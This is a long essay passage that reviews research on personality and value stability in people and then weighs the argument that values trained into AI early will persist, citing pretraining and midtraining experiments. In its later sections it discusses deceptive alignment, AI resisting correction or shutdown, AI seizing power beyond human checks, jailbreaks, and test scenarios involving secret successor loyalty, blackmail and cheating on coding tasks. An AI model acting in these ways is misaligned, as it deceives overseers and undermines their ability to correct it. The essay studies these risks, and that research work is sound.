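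These processes complicate the twin results, because people's genes influence their surroundings. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that measures of parenting, social support and life events have an average heritability of about 25%. Suppose identical twins are irritable for genetic reasons, their irritability provokes harsh treatment, and that treatment keeps them irritable. A twin study would attribute all of this to genes, even though gentler treatment might have made the twins less irritable over time.

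Dispositions last partly because genetic influences persist and partly because people's lives keep reinforcing the same tendencies. We can't infer from the genetic part of a correlation how much of a disposition would remain if the reinforcement stopped.

### Maturation from within or investment in adult roles

Researchers disagree about which of the same two causes makes adults, on average, become more conscientious and emotionally stable. Costa and McCrae held that traits mature from within. In the rival account, people mature because they commit to adult roles, such as a job or a family, that reward reliability and calm.

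Twin studies can't settle this dispute, because heritability concerns only differences between people. If all humans carry genes that make them calmer between 20 and 40, average calmness will rise, but those genes will add nothing to heritability. However, the growing environmental contribution to stability is evidence against the stronger claim that surroundings have no effect on traits.

A better test is whether people change when they take on a role. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies in which people became more conscientious and emotionally stable after starting their first job, as the investment account predicts. If demanding roles make people mature, caring for a baby should be among the most effective, but the findings on parenthood fit the account badly. Some studies found that new parents became less conscientious,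 and others found no change in any of the Big Five, especially after allowing for differences that existed before the birth.

Even the results for work are hard to interpret, because most people start their first job at an age when traits are changing anyway. They might have matured just as much without it. To tell whether the job made a difference, researchers need to compare new workers with similar people who haven't started work.

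### What life events do to traits

Bühler and colleagues pooled 44 studies with 121,187 participants. Each study had measured people before and after at least one of ten events, including marriage, divorce, the birth of a child, unemployment and retirement. Where a study had a comparison group, they calculated the effect as

effect = change in the event group − change in the comparison group

with each change in standard deviations of that group's first scores. If conscientiousness rose by 0.15 among people who started work and by 0.05 among people who didn't, the job would get credit for 0.10.

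Life events had reliable but fairly small effects, which were larger and more consistent for work events than for relationship events. Graduation, the first job, a new relationship, marriage and divorce had the strongest effects, although the outcomes included self-esteem and life satisfaction as well as the Big Five traits. The results were similar in samples with and without a comparison group, so normal ageing probably doesn't explain most of them.

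Even with a comparison group, the event may not have caused the change. People who are about to divorce may already differ from those who will stay married, and some changes begin before the event. The average gap between the two measurements was 2.45 years, which is short for judging whether an effect lasts. All the samples relied on self-reports, and 96% came from Western countries.

Other reviews give little reason to expect a clear pattern. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* compares four reviews, including the one by Bühler and colleagues, and finds that each identified some effects but these overlapped little. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, likewise call the evidence inconclusive and criticise how earlier reviews handled time and other possible causes of the changes.

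These studies make it unlikely that ordinary life events explain most personality change over a lifetime, at least if everyone responds to an event in the same direction. If people respond in opposite directions, small average effects may hide larger changes.

### What life events do to values

Values might respond more strongly to life events, which can change what people need. In *The structure of intraindividual value change*, Bardi and colleagues also found that people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more. Age made only a marginal difference once the researchers accounted for these events. Older people's values may therefore be more stable partly because they experience fewer such events.

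*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, an intervention or simply a period of time. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with a dash where the paper reported no significant pooled result.

| | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
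| Passage of time | .37 | .46 | .28 | .36 |
| Education | .31 | .32 | .29 | .23 |
| Emigration | – | .22 | .20 | .21 |
| Economic events in the region | .20 | .79 | .37 | .23 |
| War or terrorist attacks | – | .94 | – | – |
| Directed interventions | .51 | – | .50 | – |

The largest effect is that of war and terrorism on conservation values. Pop and David suggest that people come to appreciate security after losing it. This is plausible, but the estimate comes from only three samples, with a 95% confidence interval of .62 to 1.25. The estimates for economic events come from two samples each. People also valued security more after the attacks of September 2001, but that increase faded, so an effect measured soon after an attack may not last.

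The first row is the main problem for the claim that events change values. Values changed more when only the passage of time was measured than they did after emigration, in every group of values with figures for both. They also changed more than they did after education in every group except self-enhancement, where the changes were almost equal. A student whose values shift during a degree might have changed as much without going to university.

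Every figure is also positive, which is odd because conservation and openness to change are opposites on Schwartz's circle and shouldn't normally rise together. People might have rated everything as more important the second time, but it seems more likely that many of the figures show the size of a change without its direction.

If the averages ignore the direction of change, random error inflates them, because chance rises and falls no longer cancel out. In the smallest sample in the analysis, which had 36 people, chance alone would produce an average change of about .12 if the retest correlation were .60. Error would matter much less in the largest samples, which had tens of thousands of people.

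The studies' results also differed so much that Pop and David chose not to interpret an overall effect. Their analysis is good evidence that average values change over time, but weak evidence about which events cause the change. They call for follow-up measurements because it is unclear how long people keep their new priorities before returning to the old ones.

### Therapy

Therapy lets researchers study people who are trying to change. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) pooled 207 studies that measured traits during an intervention, mostly psychological or drug treatment. Traits improved by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over 24 weeks. Someone who began at the average would end up above about 64% of the original group.

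Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. The gain in emotional stability is large compared with the change seen in normal ageing. In Wright and colleagues' panels, average neuroticism fell by 0.40 standard deviations between the ages of 15 and 90.

People often start therapy when they feel especially bad, so their scores might have improved without it, even if the underlying trait stayed the same. In a later account of the review, Roberts gives several reasons to doubt that this explains all of the improvement. Treated groups changed more than control groups. Traits also changed in experiments with people who weren't in distress. The changes lasted well over a year after therapy, with no sign of fading.

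Roberts does not call any of these tests definitive. The ideal study would measure both symptoms and traits to see whether changes in one account for changes in the other, but there were too few such studies to pool. The review found no clear difference between types of therapy, but the average study had only 91 participants, too few to compare them reliably.

Most of the change happened in the first month, and it levelled off after about three months. This speed surprised the researchers most, and no existing theory of personality had predicted it. It could mean that traits are easier to change than psychologists thought, but relief from symptoms would produce the same early improvement.

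However, another review, cited in W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Personality Change*, linked being in therapy with rising neuroticism and falling conscientiousness. People whose lives are getting worse are more likely to seek therapy, which might explain the link even if therapy helps them. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because they assign people to treatment at random.

Therapy can also change a group's average on a trait without changing how its members rank relative to one another. *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* (Hengartner, von Wyl and colleagues, 2020) followed 47 outpatients in Zurich. Their average neuroticism, extraversion and openness changed modestly, but their rankings on all five traits remained very stable. Roberts told the University of Illinois news bureau that the changes found in the review don't turn an introvert into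 an extravert.

### Coaching by phone app

Many people without a mental illness would also like to change their personality. *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) reports two 16-week experiments in which people who wanted more of a trait tended to report gaining it. They also reported more of the matching behaviour in daily life. These reports may reflect real change, but people who want to be more outgoing also have a motive to see themselves that way.

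Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, tested a three-month coaching app with 1,523 people. Participants chose a trait to change and talked every day to a chatbot that gave them information, feedback and encouragement. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to wait a month before starting.

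People who received the coaching changed more than those on the waiting list. Those who wanted to increase a trait reported a rise of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted to reduce one reported a fall of 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners reported a smaller rise of 0.35 and a fall of 0.22, though the fall was not statistically significant. The changes lasted at least three months after the coaching ended.

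The waiting list provides a randomised comparison for only the first month, since everyone received the coaching after that. The longer-term results also depend on who stayed, and people who felt that the app was helping had more reason to continue. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) report in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* that only 552 of the participants, or 36%, completed the questionnaire at the end of the three months.

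Olaru and colleagues compared people being coached on one trait with people being coached on another. The changes they found often affected only part of a trait. People who wanted to become more extraverted reported being much more sociable, but no more assertive or energetic. Those working on conscientiousness became more productive and organised, but no more responsible. In this analysis, the changes reported by friends and relatives were small and not statistically significant.

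*A systematic review of volitional personality change research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) pooled seven studies of interventions for people who wanted to change their personality. The average gain was 0.22 standard deviations at the end of the intervention and 0.37 at follow-up. Most of that increase arose because only some of the studies had a follow-up, and those studies had already shown an average gain of 0.31 when the intervention ended.

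For comparison, Haehner and colleagues estimate that traits normally change by 0.04 standard deviations in three months, and by 0.14 in people who want to change but get no help. The 0.04 estimate is probably too high. It comes from a line fitted to studies with an average of about four years between measurements, and that line predicts a change of almost 0.04 even when no time has passed.

### A course for younger and older adults

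If older people's traits are more stable because those traits have become harder to change, training should affect them less than younger people's. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 80 younger and 85 older adults, whose average ages were 28 and 64. Participants met in mixed-age groups for two hours a week over eight weeks. The first half of the course dealt mainly with stress and emotions, and the second half with social skills. Participants also had daily tasks, such as planned conversations and exercises for regulating emotions.

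The table shows the average gains since the start in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages of everyone who answered each time.

| | End of course | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, younger | +0.64 | +0.68 |
| Emotional stability, older | +0.66 | +0.77 |
| Extraversion, younger | +0.34 | +0.12 |
| Extraversion, older | +0.27 | +0.13 |

Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the older group gained as much as the younger one. The researchers suggest that personality normally changes less in later life because older people have less desire to change and experience fewer events that prompt it. The older participants also did more of the weekly tasks, which could have made up for slower learning. The study was too small to rule out a slight difference between the age groups.

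The evidence that the course caused the gains is weaker, because this article analyses only people who took the course, even though the project had a randomised waiting list. *Mindful and well* (Borgdorf, Küchler and colleagues, 2025) compared the course with the waiting list on other outcomes. It found that the course reduced stress and improved mindfulness and well-being, but had no meaningful effect on the remaining broader outcomes.

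Küchler and colleagues also used a reaction-time test, which measures how quickly people pair words such as "calm" with themselves. Flattering answers are harder to give on such a test than on a questionnaire. Extraversion scores rose on the test, but emotional stability scores didn't, even though they had risen the most on the questionnaire. Either the test is too insensitive, or people changed how they described themselves more than how they automatically think of themselves.

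The participants were also unusually motivated. Of the 1,019 people who completed the screening, only 203 enrolled, and they paid a fee. The results therefore don't show what the course would do for people with no wish to change. Only 100 of the 165 were still taking part by the last questionnaire, though they didn't differ significantly from those who left.

The gain in emotional stability largely lasted, as Küchler and colleagues say of the gains in general, but between half and two-thirds of the gain in extraversion had disappeared after a year. The loss in extraversion is close to what Fraley and Roberts's model predicts for a single push, about a third of whose effect on a trait remains after a year. Emotional stability held up much better than that, possibly because people can keep practising calming exercises alone, whereas practice in being outgoing requires company, and the weekly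 group had ended.

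## The argument from human upbringing to AI values

Some writers on AI hope developers can raise an AI system much as parents raise a child, so that the good values it learns early will last as it becomes more capable. They see this as a way to achieve AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The argument has six steps.

1. People acquire many of their values as children, when they are weak and ignorant.
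2. Their adult abilities arrive later.
3. Most people do not discard their values when they gain these abilities.
4. Values can therefore survive a large growth in ability.
5. AI systems resemble people in whatever makes this possible.
6. So if developers train good values into an AI system before it has dangerous abilities, those values may also last.

Retest studies can check the claims about people, but not whether AI systems resemble people in the relevant way. The writers who come closest to making this argument each defend only part of it.

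### Turner and Pope's case for studying people

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that human values are a neglected source of evidence about AI alignment. Alignment theorists often start from an imaginary machine. In one well-known exercise, they try to specify a program with unlimited computing power that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This is hard partly because the program's concept of diamond may no longer apply as its model of physics improves.

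Turner and Pope point out that some people already care about diamonds, so there must be a true explanation of how those people came to care. Turner and Pope think that explanation is a better starting point than speculation about a machine nobody can build. They also expect the first AI systems with general human-level intelligence to form values much as people do during their lives, or at least more as people do than as the imaginary machine would.

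This expectation supports the fifth step, but Turner and Pope don't draw the conclusion. Turner, who wrote the article, explicitly rejects the reasoning that things may turn out well with slightly superhuman machines because they turn out well enough with people and dogs. The aim is to learn how people come to value things and then use that knowledge on purpose.

One critic replied that people treat each other well partly because they have similar amounts of power. People treat animals much worse, and someone who had held absolute power since birth probably wouldn't be kind either. A defender of the article objected that this was only another analogy, since it didn't explain how caring about the weak develops. Some people do care about animals, and many parents love children who are entirely in their power.

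Another critic thought that people's values seem stable only because people are so limited, and that little of what they now value would probably survive if they could alter themselves freely and become much more intelligent. Turner asked whether people who could change their values however they liked by taking a pill, and who understood what each pill did, would choose one that set them against nearly everything they now care about. They probably wouldn't, but people don't usually choose how their values change. The critic answered with the example of contraception. People once wanted sex and children together, but when contraception separated the two, many still wanted sex and no longer wanted children. On this view, we look back at whatever values survived and call them our true values. Turner disagreed and suggested that the two desires had separate origins. Whatever their origins, the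 example concerns what happened when people gained a new power, which is the situation that matters for AI.

### Which comes first, good values or dangerous abilities?

Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that an AI system will easily work out what people want without caring about it. Its motives may match ours during training, while its abilities are limited, but diverge once those abilities grow. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have offspring, yet people went on to invent birth control.

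Pope replied under Soares's post that evolution and machine learning work too differently for one to predict the other. He also said that Soares had missed the point that, as systems become more capable, developers will get an aligned one before they get one that could destroy civilisation by itself, because human values are easy for a learning system to pick up and act on.

That claim concerns the second and sixth steps of the argument, that values can come before dangerous abilities, and leaves open whether those values would last. Sam Marks pointed out this gap in a comment under Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). If training rewards a model for looking good to its evaluators, it may learn to deceive them, even if real goodness is easy to learn. Developers could stop training before that happens, but Marks wanted a stronger case that the model's values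 would be robust enough by then.

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton makes a narrower claim about deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues a goal its developers didn't intend but behaves well in training so that nobody changes that goal. Wheaton considers this very unlikely if the model understands what its developers want before it starts to pursue goals in earnest. The argument is about how a model acquires good goals, and a model that acquired them without deception could still lose them later.

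In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel (2025), who develops AI systems himself, thinks the important task is to raise our "mind children" well, and that their early learning experiences will help shape their effect on the world. He grants that nothing can guarantee a good outcome. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim that early values would be hard to remove. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, they want developers to teach values from the beginning of training.

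### Human abilities settle before human values

Childhood would be a good precedent for AI only if children's values settled before their abilities grew. But ability grows fastest in the years when people's rankings on traits and values are least stable. Breit and colleagues report that reasoning, memory and mental speed improve through childhood and adolescence and begin to decline after young adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing into late adulthood.

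People's rankings on cognitive ability settle early. In the studies that Breit and colleagues pooled, the stability of these rankings was low among preschool children, rose rapidly during childhood and levelled off by about age 20. The pattern held after correction for measurement error. The table compares ability with traits and values, using some of the closest figures available.

| Age at first test | Cognitive ability | Personality traits | Values |
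|---|---|---|---|
| Early childhood | just above .20 over 6 years (infants) | .31 over 6.7 years | – |
| About 12 to 14 | above .70 over 6 years | .45 over 3 years (conscientiousness, Spain) | .38 over 3 years (Jewish Israelis) |
| About 20 | .76 over 5 years | .54 over 6.7 years | .34 over 12 years (Netherlands) |

At ages 12 to 14, children's rankings on ability are more stable over six years than teenagers' rankings on values are over three, and the longer interval for ability makes the contrast stronger. Part of the gap exists because ability tests are more reliable than measures of values. Correcting for unreliability raises a correlation of .70 for ability to .79, assuming a reliability of .89, the average in the studies that reported one. The Israeli figure for values rises to about .55 after correction.

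At age 12, children's abilities still have a lot of room to grow. It is already fairly clear which children are the most able, but still quite uncertain which of them will care most about power or tradition. Estimates that link several short studies put the correlation between values at 7 and at 40 close to zero, although this method may miss some part of a person's values that lasts. Nobody has yet measured whether children's values last into adulthood in an ordinary group of people.

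Adults are a better precedent, because many people gain knowledge, money and authority between 30 and 60 while their value priorities change slowly. The Dutch panel implies a true correlation of about .80 between people's values twelve years apart. Settled values can evidently survive moderate growth in what a person can do. But a woman of 50 who runs the company she joined at 30 doesn't reason many times better than she did then.

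The average direction of change gives the argument more support. Adults tend to become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and in several panel studies they came to care more about other people's welfare and less about power or personal gain. If AI systems changed in this way as they became more capable, few people would mind that they hadn't kept their original values.

The timing weakens this reading. Reasoning is still improving in the teenage years, yet conscientiousness tends to dip in early adolescence, and the Israeli pupils came to value power slightly more between about 14 and 17. Much of the change for the better comes in the twenties and thirties, after most of the growth in reasoning is over, so greater ability is unlikely to cause it directly. Goertzel believes that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, citing mammals as both cleverer and more compassionate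 than reptiles. That may be true across species even if the two don't rise together within a human life. But mammals also care for their young, and this could explain their compassion without intelligence being a cause.

### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's values

Low rank-order stability weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because it concerns differences between people. Suppose that everyone rates the importance of helping others on a seven-point scale. The average is 6 and the standard deviation 0.5 at both age 10 and age 40, and the correlation between the two ages is zero. A child's score then doesn't predict their score as an adult, but only about one person in 30,000 scores below 4 at each age, so nearly everyone has kept the value.

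Developers similarly need a system to keep caring enough about people's welfare, and how much it cares compared with other systems matters much less. The best human evidence for this would be that people share core values and keep them as they grow up. There is some evidence of this, since most people value benevolence well above power. But other priorities can differ widely between teenagers and adults, as hedonism did in Israel.

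Even if everyone keeps certain core values from childhood, early learning may not be the reason. The same inborn feelings might reinforce those values every day, or other people might punish those who abandon them. Retest studies can't separate these explanations, so it is unknown whether core values taught early would persist in an AI system.

One participant in the discussion of Turner and Pope's article saw the differences between people as a reason for optimism. If some people are much kinder than others, whatever makes them kinder can evidently be increased. Picking out the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, because ten such choices can distinguish among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, people.

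An early selection like this loses much of its value if the trait isn't stable. The top scorer among 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If kindness were as stable as the average trait in Project Talent, with a true correlation of .31 over fifty years, the kindest of 1,000 sixteen-year-olds would on average be only 1.0 standard deviation above the average at 66. They would be kinder than 84% of people, but no longer exceptional. Understanding what produces kindness would be much more useful than selecting for it early.

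### Genes and upbringing

*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a child's reaction to kindness or a lecture depends on how human brains work, so an AI system put in a human kindergarten would react differently. A critic in another online debate argued similarly that a chess program installed in a loving family's house for ten years would learn a great deal about chess but would not learn the family's values.

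The supplement also cites the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed because human nature persisted. This is evidence that some inborn dispositions survive determined efforts to change them, but the selflessness the state tried to teach did not take hold. Twin studies also suggest that genes help people keep their rank on a trait, so part of the stability we see in people may owe little to upbringing.

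A language model has no genes to pull it back towards the values its developers taught it, which makes those values less likely to persist than a person's. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, may have a similar stabilizing effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to revert to what they learned during that stage. This would help a value persist only if developers had built it in during pretraining.

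Human parents can't count on passing on their values, even though biology helps them. *Analogy of AI alignment as raising a child* (Scher, 2022) mentions the memoir *Educated*, in which parents try very hard to make their child follow their religion. Scher adds that such efforts sometimes fail, and that children, unlike AI systems, don't become superintelligent.

### Who controls later experience

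People help preserve their own dispositions by choosing surroundings that suit them. A model normally has no such choice, because its developers decide what it will train on next. Whether this makes its values more or less likely to last depends on what the developers do. If they keep rewarding honesty at every stage, it may be more likely to last than in a person who falls into bad company, but it may be less likely to last if they reward the model for finishing tasks by any means.

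Developers can also change a model much more directly than anyone can change a person. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, and training can alter all of them. Parents and teachers can only influence a child through the experiences they offer. Even therapy, which most clients want to work, changes traits only moderately on average. Pope considers direct access to the weights a major advantage, and says in a comment on Soares's post that it gives developers better control even if they don't understand how the system works inside.

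Developers' direct access to a model makes any given value less likely to persist through further training, including a good one that they damage by accident. It also lets them repair the damage if they notice it. Most models' weights stay fixed between training runs, so in that respect a model in use is more likely to stay the same than a person, who may be changed by adolescence or the loss of a job.

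It is unclear whether developers should want a model to hold its values as firmly as people do. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith observes that people dislike being brainwashed and don't let others shut them down. An AI with the same attitude would resist correction, which would be a serious problem if its early values turned out to be slightly wrong. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, suggests a model closer to a conscientious objector. It would refuse to take part in something abhorrent but would not try to stop people from retraining it.

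### Power without equals

A child grows up to be one adult among many. Other adults can refuse to cooperate, call the police or vote someone out of office, so even a person whose kindness has faded usually has good reasons to behave decently. We can't tell from ordinary lives how much of this decent behavior would remain without those reasons.

An AI system much more capable than people might not face the same limits they do. No longitudinal study has followed people who became far more powerful than everyone else combined, so the effect of such power on early values is unknown. If people's values last in large part because of outside pressure, values would be less likely to last in a system that had escaped it. Exceptions would also matter more, because a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same fault, whereas the few callous people in a society live among others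 who can restrain them.

Carlsmith agrees that giving an AI system unlimited power would be risky, but says the same of giving it to a human. He takes this as a reason not to build such a system, at least for now, and to aim instead for AI that follows instructions safely and helps people handle the next steps. He also argues that strange motives need not lead to disaster, because a model may behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations without doing so in the ones where it could seize power.

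Limiting AI systems' power is a sensible way to keep the human comparison useful, since it would keep the systems closer to the conditions in which people's values are known to hold up. But safety would then depend much more on maintaining those limits and less on the values the systems learned early. Soares would answer that some developer may exceed the limits before anyone understands the systems well enough.

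### Skills first, values afterwards

The comparison with childhood is also inaccurate about the order of today's training. According to Aydin and colleagues, language models gain most of their skills in pretraining, before developers use examples and rewards in post-training to turn them into helpful assistants with acceptable values. A person raised in this order would learn physics, law and persuasion from millions of strangers before being taught ethics.

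If what a model learns first also goes deepest, this order makes the values from post-training less likely to persist. Aydin and colleagues think early learning does go deepest. They compare post-training to putting lipstick on a pig, and point to how easily users can jailbreak leading models (get them to ignore their rules with a clever prompt). Jailbreaks are evidence that the rules are shallow, but they aren't quite the same problem as values fading over time, since a kind person can be tricked into doing harm without becoming less kind.

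Learning skills first may also make it easier to give a model the right values. Carlsmith notes that natural selection could not make early creatures care directly about their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A model that has read a vast amount of human writing has some concept of goodness before post-training begins, so developers may be able to attach its motives to that concept. A toddler, by contrast, learns to share long before working out what fairness requires. It is unknown whether values instilled in a model this way would last longer.

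An AI system can understand a value without holding it. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out that a system doesn't become drunk by imitating a drunk person. Soares imagines a system trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might copy his habits of thought perfectly and use them to notice that it isn't human, that the people training it want to use it for their own ends, and that it should find out what it really wants. The same habits of thought could lead to different conclusions in a mind with different motives.

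Aydin and colleagues propose to change the order by "raising" models instead of training them. Pretraining normally presents text by many authors in random order, which they say produces a mixture of personas with no single point of view. They would rewrite the text as the experience of one continuing "I". In their example, the text of *Moby Dick* would follow a statement that "I" am reading it today. A dry article on forestry might become a conversation in which a kind grandfather explains how to look after a forest.

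The material would also progress from simple to difficult, as in school. Early texts might define honesty, later ones might describe historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and the last would present hard dilemmas in medicine or law. The model would learn facts and values together from the start, which Aydin and colleagues expect would make it harder for the model to use its knowledge against its values. They accept that the model has to learn basic language first, so even this plan wouldn't put values before every skill.

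The plan is to have existing models rewrite the text, since there is too much to rewrite by hand. Aydin and colleagues argue that these teacher models can be trusted even though users can jailbreak them, because nobody would be trying to trick them while they worked. This addresses deliberate attacks but not faults that a teacher shows unprompted, such as flattery or a subtle bias, which could end up in every page the student model is trained on. Developers would also have to choose the values before training starts, and companies that want a neutral model to adapt to their own purposes might not buy the result.

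The proposal would make the order of AI training more like that of human development, but human development gives only limited reason to think that this order is what makes values last. Aydin and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on comparisons with people, though they add that people are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has aligned. They call earlier attempts to use human feedback during pretraining encouraging, but present no experiment of their own. Their expectation that early values would be harder to remove therefore depends heavily on the example of children, whose values are still changing when they leave school.

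## What happens to dispositions trained into language models early

Researchers can train a language model several times from scratch, changing some of the early data each time and keeping the later training the same. Any lasting difference between the versions must then come from the early data or from chance variation between training runs. Researchers can't run this experiment on children, so they have to infer the effects of early experience by comparing twins and retesting the same people over time.

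### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, selected set of texts. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers may then use preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers or actions that score well.

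### Early documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues compared four models trained on different text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the team added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

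The team then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question. A model choosing at random would score 50%.

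All four models then received the same post-training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows their scores on questions about topics the artificial documents covered, with a prompt stating that the model was an AI.

| Early data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 31% |
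| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 27% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 12% |

Training a language model on documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment from 45% to 9%. On questions that none of the documents covered, misalignment fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right answers. Post-training narrowed the gap in misalignment between this model and the one trained on ordinary text from 36 to 29 percentage points.

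Before post-training, the four models barely differed on a test of the Big Five traits. A model can apparently acquire a strong tendency to choose well in dilemmas about AI without becoming noticeably more agreeable or conscientious in general.

### A rank-order test for models

This experiment resembles a test of rank-order stability, since models that start out different are tested before and after the same later training. The well-behaved model stayed first, but the one trained on documents about misbehaving AI moved from last to second. The rank correlation is .40, though this is based on only four models. The team also trained seven other versions, which differed mainly in when the extra documents were added. The published scores for all eleven give a rank correlation of .79.

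That figure can't be compared directly with the correlations for people. The team deliberately made the models very different from one another, and a wide spread raises a correlation. The team also trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary by chance between runs on the same data.

The misbehaving model's rise to second place has at least two possible explanations. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The model may also never have had a firm disposition to misbehave, since its first score, 51%, was close to chance.

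### The pull of pretraining

The experiment builds on an earlier finding that models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour. For *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues trained earlier versions of models on data from a later stage, and later versions on data from an earlier stage. Going back was easier than going forward, leaving less training error for every model and dataset they tried. They also found that models return quickly towards their pretrained behaviour when further training works to reverse post-training, for example by using unsafe answers after safe ones. They call this quick return "rebound", and the general tendency to revert "elasticity".

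*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the explanation that pretraining affects a model more strongly than post-training because it uses far more data. On this account, the further post-training has moved a model from its pretrained state, the faster the model should return to it. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but got worse faster when then trained on bad ones.

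Elasticity can appear only when someone trains the language model again, whereas the constant factor in Fraley and Roberts's model of personality acts every year.

Tice and colleagues tested whether harmless training would be enough to cause a rebound. After post-training, they trained their models on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the scores they had at the end of post-training, and the misbehaving one did not move from 27% back towards 51%, as it should have if it were reverting. This is compatible with the rebound Ji and colleagues found, because that came from training that opposed the earlier lessons, whereas programming exercises have little to do with them.

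### Does it matter how early?

A disposition might last because the model learned it early or because the model saw a lot of data that taught it. The other versions in *Alignment Pretraining* received the extra documents at different times. Each cell shows the misalignment score before and after post-training. The version trained on ordinary web text alone scored 45% before and 41% after.

| When the extra documents came | Well-behaved AI | Misbehaving AI |
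|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9%, then 12% | 51%, then 27% |
| Only in midtraining | 6%, then 20% | 67%, then 47% |
| Only in a short stage after midtraining | 1%, then 14% | 74%, then 48% |

Documents shown late in training had the largest immediate effect. After post-training, good behaviour was slightly stronger in the model that had learned it throughout training than in the one that had learned it at the very end, but the first model had seen about ten times as many of the documents. Bad behaviour lasted better when it was learned late. These results give little reason to think that starting early makes a disposition last.

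In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The study is a partial test of "model raising", which several members of the team had proposed. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each reflection, an AI assistant comments on the document in light of a constitution, a written set of principles. One model was trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in midtraining. Both then had the same post-training.

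Training on the reflections from the start made a clear difference to the models' values. The researchers gave the models dilemmas in which each choice favours some values over others, and used the choices to rank 16 values for each model. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the model trained on the reflections from the start, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the model trained on them late and for models never trained on them. The early model also chose the risky option in dilemmas less often than the late one, by about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for models with 3 billion. The larger models also had five times as much training data, so either size or data could explain the wider gap.

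Training on the reflections late made models at least as resistant to jailbreaks as training on them early. How much timing matters may therefore depend on the behaviour, and also on the documents, since Tice and colleagues mostly used stories and articles about AI systems, while the reflections were in the assistant's own voice. In a small-scale comparison, third-person reflections did little to make models follow the constitution.

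The early values also needed support from later training. Their advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training examples expressed the same character as the reflections. In one test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had seen the reflections in pretraining still cited that article, but only about a fifth as often as it did after full post-training. A model without the reflections never cited it.

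When Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, they all followed the constitution less well. The early models still followed it better than the others, and adding 3,000 of the old safety examples restored most of what the models had lost. But the models are small, and the researchers leave open whether the early values would survive reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning models and agent tasks

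In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI midtrained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about misbehaving AI. A third version received neither set. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the documents' effect.

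The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents:

| Test | Result after training in reasoning |
|---|---|
| Two-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | The expected order, but with smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests, including deception and blackmail | No consistent difference between good and bad documents |
| Agent tasks, including impossible coding problems that tempt a model to cheat | No significant difference between the three versions on average |

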